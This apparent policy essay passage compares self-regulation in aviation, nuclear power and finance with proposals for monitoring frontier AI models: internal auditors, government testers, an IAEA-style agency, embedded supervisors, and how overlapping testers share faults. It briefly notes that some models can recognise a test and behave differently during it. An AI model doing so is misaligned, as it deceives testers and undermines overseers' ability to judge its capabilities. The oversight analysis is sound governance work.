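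Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. House investigators found failures by Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and serious errors by the government, as Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the finding of "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but Boeing later admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about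 the software.

Several of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of problems but did not report them to the agency. In 2016, according to Business Jet Traveler, one raised concerns inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, and the design did not change enough. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, while federal guidelines assume four. No rule required Boeing to share that result.

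The aircraft had met the FAA's requirements. "It was compliant and not safe, and people died," the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters, according to Good Morning America. An AI developer could likewise follow its own safety framework exactly and still release a dangerous model.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the employees a manufacturer chooses, and those employees can speak directly to FAA staff. Managers who pressure these employees risk a fine. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including any system that can move the controls without the pilot. The FAA also can't delegate judgements about new critical features until it has checked the assumptions behind them, such as how fast pilots react.

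These changes protect the company's reporting of bad news to the regulator. The FAA can act on that news by refusing to certify an aircraft, but CAISI has no comparable power.

### Nuclear power: private ratings with a regulator behind them

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and by the end of the year the plant operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

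*The United States of America Tenth National Report*, written by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), describes how INPO reviews nuclear plants. A team visits each plant about every two years. A full peer review takes about 18 to 25 experts, some on loan from other operating companies, who examine maintenance, training and management and watch the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO then scores the plant from 1 to 5 and presents the findings to the company's chief executive. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), 1 means excellent and 5 means the safety margin is substantially smaller than it should be.

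The public doesn't see the scores, because INPO argues that staff would stop speaking frankly if the scores were published. But the industry's mutual insurer reads the reports, and a bad one can raise a company's premiums. If a company ignores its problems, INPO's chief executive goes to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and as a last resort can suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member. Suspension would have made it hard for a company to get the insurance that federal rules require plant owners to carry.

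The NRC can also shut a plant down. King and Lenox recount that INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Industry leaders tend to give the regulator less credit. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and tough private reviews, not to penalties or federal authority. Both explanations are probably right, since a private warning is more persuasive when everyone knows a shutdown could follow.

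In the early 1980s the typical nuclear plant produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, INPO reported, the median plant was above 91 percent and most had no such shutdowns. INPO was not solely responsible for the improvement, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. Operators had a strong commercial motive too, since a reactor that keeps shutting down sells less electricity. By contrast, an AI developer usually loses money by delaying a model for more tests.

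The system has had failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had stopped it.

Secrecy has also kept safety warnings from the public. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But about 12 times in two years, the NRC had decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the operators privately. This was a small share, since the NRC issued about 180 notices in that time. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the operators.

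The United States is now testing how well INPO works with a less active regulator. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) announces changes that will cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, which the commission justifies by the industry's good record. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) adds that by 2028 plant operators will lead their own security drills while the NRC observes. Ella Nilsen of CNN reported that the cuts allow more self-policing. A good record is a reasonable argument for fewer inspections, but the operators achieved that record under the old level of scrutiny, and it may take years to find out whether they needed that scrutiny.

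### Finance: examiners, brokers and auditors

Government examiners work inside the largest American banks all year. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to these examiners. The day-to-day work may be similar, but bank examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

Even good access is not enough unless someone makes the company fix the problems that inspectors find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved problems that government supervisors had identified, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve had the power to force changes but was slow to use it.

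The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. The industry therefore pays for most of the inspections but does not have final authority over the standards. FINRA did not catch Bernard Madoff. His brokerage was a member, but he ran his fraud through an investment business largely outside the brokers' rules. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite repeated complaints.

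In 2004 the SEC tried a weaker arrangement with the big investment banks, a voluntary programme in which it relied heavily on the banks' own assessments of their risks. Bear Stearns, one of the participants, nearly failed in March 2008 after misjudging the housing market. That September the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

Accounting firms used to review one another's work. In December 2001, within weeks of the energy company Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte completed a favourable review of Arthur Andersen, the firm that had approved Enron's misleading accounts. Peer review worked much better in the nuclear power industry, where an engineer who overlooked a fault at another plant risked an accident that would hurt the whole industry. An accounting firm that criticised a rival, by contrast, could expect to be criticised when it was reviewed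 in turn.

In 2002, Congress took oversight of auditors away from the profession and gave it to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. The SEC appoints its members, and most of its money comes from fees on listed companies, so an audit firm can't cut its budget. The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year, then publishes them if the firm hasn't fixed the problems, which gives the firm a reason to act.

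Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and many audits are still poor. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46 percent of the audits inspected. Inspectors often pick risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. But before 2002 nobody independent of the profession was measuring how often auditors lacked enough evidence.

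### Four conditions, applied to AI

The self-regulation arrangements that worked better had agreed measures, members who were harmed by one another's failures, a public authority that could step in, and a real sanction. A few cases can't prove that all four are necessary, but the arrangements that lacked some of them did worse.

| | Agreed measures | Shared harm from failures | Public authority | Sanction on members |
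|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Practices, with no required results | Reputation | None enforcing the codes | Expulsion, never used |
| Boeing before 2020 | Detailed rules, with gaps | Weak, since rivals could win its orders | The FAA, dependent on Boeing for information | Refusal to certify |
| INPO | Common criteria and scores | Strong | The NRC | Higher premiums, suspension |
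| Brokers | A common rulebook | Moderate | The SEC | Fines, expulsion from the business |
| Auditors since 2002 | Common auditing standards | Moderate | The oversight board and the SEC | Fines, loss of the right to audit |
| AI companies under the Accord | Control standards due in January | Moderate | No assigned authority | None |

Frontier AI has some common measures, such as the hacking tasks that British and American testers have set for several companies' models. But the companies have not agreed on what score indicates danger, or even on which abilities to track. The Accord's January standards may settle some of this.

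When one AI developer fails, the others share some of the damage. After the Medicare intrusion, for example, Australia began considering reporting rules that would apply to every developer, not only OpenAI. But a developer can gain from a rival's trouble. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, Anthropic's customers could switch to a competitor the same day. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s, by contrast, couldn't take each other's customers because they sold electricity in their own regions. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) also describes free riding. Chinese developers, for instance, would benefit from public trust in AI whether or not they helped to earn it.

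The European Commission and the US government both have some power to step in. But they mostly lack the routine knowledge that the NRC has of each nuclear site, so they would have to act on what the company told them, as the FAA did with Boeing. INPO, a private body that inspects only nuclear plants, has a budget of about $110 million, eleven times CAISI's.

The clearest gap is the lack of a sanction. The Accord's signatories couldn't easily create one themselves because, as King and Lenox point out, competition law often restricts how rivals may punish one another. Brokers can discipline one another because Congress gave their organisation legal authority. Insurance could provide some discipline, as it does for reactors, but AI developers have no comparable duty to carry it and insurers have little history on which to base prices.

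### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear reactor operators know fairly well what to look for. They can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation, and a reactor doesn't behave differently during an inspection. AI testers can't be sure that they have found everything a model can do, and some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it. An AI industry body could therefore enforce its tests strictly and still miss a dangerous capability.

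AI products also change too fast for most of these systems. INPO reviews a plant every two years and a company's headquarters every six. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a review every two years would miss many models. Resident examiners can keep up better because they don't have to wait for the next visit. The Boeing arrangement of delegated staff would also keep up better, but with the same conflict of interest.

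Six AI companies can agree on a rule more easily than 160 chemical companies can, but their small number also makes peer review harder. INPO borrows many of its reviewers from other operators, and OpenAI is unlikely to let a Google engineer study how it trains its models. The oil industry faced this problem when it considered copying INPO after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* warned that oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear operators, have trade secrets to protect, and face greater antitrust concerns. All three points apply at least as strongly to AI developers.

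It is also hard to expel a member when there are so few. Criminal charges over Enron destroyed Arthur Andersen in 2002 and left four large audit firms. Three years later, prosecutors settled with one of the four, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three. A government that relies on a few AI companies for its defence may be just as reluctant to shut one out. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a short launch delay, would be more believable.

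AI is easier to check than a reactor or an airliner in one respect. Testers can run the same model through a dangerous situation a thousand times without hurting anyone, provided the test environment is secure, and the company can keep a complete record of each run. AI developers could therefore gather far more evidence about rare failures than Boeing had about the 737's software, and an outside reviewer could repeat the tests.

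## How should the work be divided?

An outside reviewer can repeat a developer's tests only if someone has given the reviewer that job and access to the model. Proposals differ on who should get the job. Developers, governments, private auditors and international bodies can all contribute something useful, but each has a weakness that makes it a poor choice to do all the work.

### What each party does best

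Developers know their models best and can test them during training. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes internal auditors who would examine a company's models, the systems built around them and the company's governance. Because these auditors would work at the company continuously, they could keep up with a model that changes every few weeks.

However, the company profits from reassuring results, so internal auditors need someone senior to protect them. Stelling and colleagues found little evidence of such protection in the twelve frameworks they assessed in 2025. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25 percent for a board committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. The Accord's board committees may improve on this.

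Governments can compel companies to cooperate, and they have secret information about threats. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, most of them American, in areas such as aircraft certification and medical software. Public bodies did more of the work where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. All four conditions apply to frontier AI. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to run the safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms would audit companies' governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access. But the comparison doesn't measure how well the audits worked, so the pattern may partly reflect what governments happened to choose.

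Public testers also need money and political independence. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of staff, far more than CAISI could pay on its current budget. Officials who want to promote their country's AI industry may not want to publish bad news about it.

Private auditors can specialise and hire faster. Brundage and colleagues argue that with auditors, the public would not have to rely on companies to grade themselves or on governments to have all the necessary expertise. But auditors have no right to enter a company, and a company that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) suggests that a regulator choose the auditors. It also suggests that an oversight board consider requiring companies to change auditors regularly and barring auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

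*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and proposes that private bodies certify developers. A government commission would license these bodies and could revoke the licence of a negligent one, to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body. This should help, but the commission might not discover the negligence until after a dangerous release.

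An international body would be most useful to countries without a frontier developer, which face the risks but can rarely test an unreleased model. It could also reassure governments that other countries were not neglecting safety. But it could inspect only with the host country's consent, and the countries where most frontier AI is developed have the strongest reasons to refuse.

### What can a government learn as an ordinary customer?

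*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments track AI continuously, much as they track inflation. Governments would set the objectives and own the main data and tools, and outside researchers would do some of the work. One of the paper's examples was a 2019 study in which NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a constant stream of such results because developers keep updating their systems.

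The plan was for government officials to examine published research and products that any customer could buy, without privileged access to companies' information. This made it cheap and hard for companies to oppose, but it left out unreleased models, which were involved in several of the 2026 intrusions.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such a system, new AI products would take governments by surprise and lead to hurried, uninformed laws. The export directive that gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply was hurried, but the United States already had a testing centre by then, so a lack of measurement can't be the whole explanation. Whittlestone and Clark also warned that a government might set up a measurement body with no connection to the officials who make decisions. CAISI is in a similar position under Executive Order 14409, which assigns it no part in deciding which models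 the government reviews.

### Reporting before it is too late

Barnett (2026), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more concerned with timing. *The Closing Window* examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. A government that learns about a dangerous model after training therefore has far fewer options.

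Barnett wants governments, at a minimum, to protect whistleblowers and make developers report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of AI chips. Further options are outside audits, resident inspectors and interviews with staff. The longer-term aim is to keep open the option of an international limit on the computing power used for training, but a government could adopt the reporting rules without wanting such a limit.

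The main difficulty is that a company can report only what it has found. Barnett concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. This is a weak reason to ban a particular model, because it could apply to almost any model. It is a much stronger reason to require reporting, which is a small burden and which a government can easily stop requiring.

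### An international agency with inspectors

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a gradual route to international inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, is the model. Countries would first regulate their own developers in four phases:

1. Developers assess the risks before a large training run, and may eventually need approval to start one.
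2. They protect their models better against theft.
3. Large data centres report how customers use their chips, and auditors check the reports.
4. Independent testers examine each model, and a regulator may decide whether the developer can release it.

The international agency would develop in five phases. Government institutes would first test frontier models, then share their methods through a network, and then agree common standards at summits. In the fourth phase, the agency would monitor whether countries and companies met the standards, and in the fifth, its inspectors would enter data centres.

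Much of the monitoring could be remote. An auditor could send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answered too late might be busy with an undeclared training run. A frontier run needs so many chips that checking a small sample would often be enough to detect it. If 5 percent of a data centre's chips were working on a secret run, checking 60 chips at random would find at least one of those about 95 percent of the time.

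Countries would have a strong reason to join. Under a companion treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (the NPT), only those that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is software, which is much easier to hide than uranium. Belfield replies that training still needs huge, visible buildings, and that a run in 2030 might draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. That is a good answer for now, but it will weaken as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years at the slowest rate, and less than that in one year at the fastest. Inspecting chips also shows only that a company is training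 a model, not what the model can do, so the agency would still need testers.

Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China. Leaving China out would make the agency easier to set up, but it could not then reassure its members about their main competitor. Barnett wants an agreement between the United States and China, and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. Barnett is right that a limit on training would need China's participation, but a smaller agency could still develop common tests.

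Recent events have set back even the early phases. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had required American developers to report large training runs. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from Britain, which belongs to the same testing network. The IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections, and at that pace an AI agency founded in 2027 would be ready to inspect in 2040.

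### Several centres, each with its own lever

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose measures that can begin without a treaty. They argue that no single organisation controls frontier AI, so several partly independent ones should each use the power they have. Developers can publicly name the people who can stop a release. Investors can withhold money, legislatures can attach conditions to budgets, and hospitals and banks can refuse to buy from a developer that won't say who is in control.

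They would also place a supervisor inside each developer, paid from a common fund, whom the company could not dismiss. The supervisor could stop a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or releasing a model above a stated level of capability. A contract would give the supervisor this power, and a law would later make it hard for the company to escape. A separate body of five to seven people would judge companies' public answers about who holds control, without testing any models.

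Developers would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If a company finished a model every 90 days and its only review team needed 120 days for each, the team would start reviewing the fourth model on the day the company finished the fifth. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that these figures do not measure safety, since a long review can still be a bad one.

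The plan depends on organisations using these powers, which they may not do. An investor may profit from a fast release, and a hospital may want the best model. Even a supervisor with legal authority may hesitate. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but still had not used its strongest power when the bank collapsed in 2023. If five kinds of organisation can each object to a model, each may wait for another to do it.

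### Do overlapping monitors catch each other's mistakes?

Having several testers look for the same dangerous ability raises the chance that at least one will find it. If each tester working independently has a 70 percent chance of finding it, the chance is 91 percent with two testers and 97.3 percent with three.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested whether people who share a task behave this way. In each of two experiments, about 60 people searched simulated breast scans for a rare target, the letter E. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second checker in a pair. In the first experiment, where partners could not see each other's results, people working alone found 40 percent of the targets. Pairs found 71 percent between them, slightly more than the roughly 64 percent expected from two people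 working separately.

In the second experiment, the second checkers saw marks that seemed to come from a reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while the first checkers spent 8.9. In the final part the marks stopped, so the second checkers had to find every target themselves. The pairs still found 67 percent of the targets, compared with 36 percent for people working alone.

Giving two people the same task did worse in some earlier studies that Cymek reviews. Two people monitoring an autopilot at the same time caught no more failures than one person. In one simulation of a chemical plant, people with a partner made so many fewer checks that the pair covered no more than one person alone.

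In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues against overlap, saying that adding guards at a nuclear site may make it less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists Sagan's three reasons: one fault can defeat every guard, guards may leave the work to one another, and people may take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported two of the three, including the danger of a shared fault, though simulation results depend heavily on the assumptions used.

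Shared faults are a particular danger in AI testing because most monitors get the model from its developer. Suppose two testers each miss a dangerous ability in 30 cases out of 100, 20 of them because the developer gave both testers the wrong version. If their other mistakes are independent, both will miss the ability in about 21 cases, compared with 9 if all their mistakes were independent. Adding a third tester with the same version would reduce this only to about 20.

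It would help more if one tester got the model in a different way, such as through the ordinary customer access that Whittlestone and Clark proposed. An official who bought a business account from Larkfield could have discovered that the hacking filter was missing, even if Larkfield had sent every other tester a version that had it.

Overlap between monitors will work as its supporters expect if the monitors gather their evidence separately, record their conclusions before seeing anyone else's, and each answer for what they miss. The sceptics will be right if every monitor relies on the developer's account, knows that a respected tester has already approved the model, and can blame somebody else for a failure. Overlap helped recently when METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report and found a difference that readers could not have seen. But in another recent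 case, neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built Anthropic's hacking tests, checked whether the test machines were connected to the internet.

Cymek's experiments were about finding letters, so they offer only tentative evidence about institutions. Together with these cases, though, they support having several teams test a model independently while one named person remains responsible for each decision. Dangerous abilities are more likely to be found when several teams look for them, but having those teams share the decision would recreate the problem of many hands.

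### Who would do each of the eight steps?

The table shows who would do each step of capability monitoring under the four proposals. Some proposals concern AI policy more broadly, so a few entries are the closest match.

| Step | Whittlestone and Clark | Belfield | Barnett | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what to measure | Government | Government institutes, later the agency | Government | Independent body |
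| Set a threshold | Nobody named | Governments and companies, at summits | Governments, by computing power | Developer, later a contract |
| Get access | Government, as a customer | Independent testers, by law | Government, through required reports | Supervisor, by contract and later by law |
| Run the tests | Government and contractors | Developers and independent testers | Developers, perhaps with auditors | Supervisor's team |
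| Interpret the results | Government | Regulators and independent assessors | Government | Supervisor |
| Decide what to do | Policymakers, with no set procedure | Regulator | Governments | Named person at the developer; the supervisor can stop some actions |
| Report | Government teams to policymakers | Developers to governments | Developers to governments | Developer to the supervisor, with a public summary |
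| Check that somebody acted | Government, for products on sale | Regulators and inspectors | Resident inspectors, if a government wants them | Supervisor |

None of the four papers covers capability thresholds well. Whittlestone and Clark leave them out, and Belfield assigns them to summits that have so far let companies write their own. Barnett doubts that anyone can yet set reliable ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with each developer's own thresholds, which makes it easier to see when a developer breaks its commitments but doesn't stop it from making weak ones.

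The proposals also focus on informing governments, supervisors or the general public, and none creates a clear duty to warn the people most at risk. After Larkfield's test, a hospital would have needed a prompt warning and advice on what to fix, but a public summary might not include that advice.

The final check is also weak. Belfield's inspectors would look mainly at chips, and Barnett treats resident inspectors as optional. The supervisor could more easily discover that engineers postponed a filter, but Rosenbacke and colleagues focus more on decisions than on whether each safeguard works for every customer. Regularly testing the released product through ordinary accounts would fill much of this gap at little cost.

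### What if two monitors disagree?

Suppose British testers match Larkfield's own score of 11 successes in 20 attempts, just above its threshold, while American testers report 6 in 20. The two teams should first compare their methods, including which version of the model they tested, what tools they gave it and whether its refusals were turned off.

If the methods match, chance could easily explain the difference. The combined result is 17 out of 40, or 42.5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 29 to 58 percent, so the testers need more attempts. If the methods differ, averaging the scores would be a mistake, because a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. The higher score should stand unless somebody finds a fault in the test, such as a clue that gave away the answer.

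Someone also has to decide what happens to the launch in the meantime. Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest to proposing a rule for this. Under their proposal, a concern would go to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could order a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend, and the company could appeal quickly. Anyone who overrode a stop would have to give their name and reasons in public.

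They do not set the time limits. Ten days would probably be enough to repeat a disputed hacking test together, and the stop should then lapse unless the new evidence supports it. Otherwise a single mistaken tester could delay a product for months. More monitors will also raise more false alarms. In Cymek's first experiment, pairs raised nearly twice as many as people working alone.

Some disagreements are matters of judgement that more testing won't settle. METR and Anthropic could examine the same figures and still disagree about whether AI research had sped up enough to cross a threshold. The person responsible should then decide, and publish both opinions as far as security allows. If they decide to go ahead, they should also explain in writing why the more worrying opinion is wrong.

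Disagreements between countries are harder to resolve because no international body exists to settle them. Belfield's agency might eventually take on that role. Until then, British and American testers could agree to record their conclusions separately before exchanging full results. If they still disagreed, each government could apply its own law to sales in its own country, but neither could make the other delay a launch.
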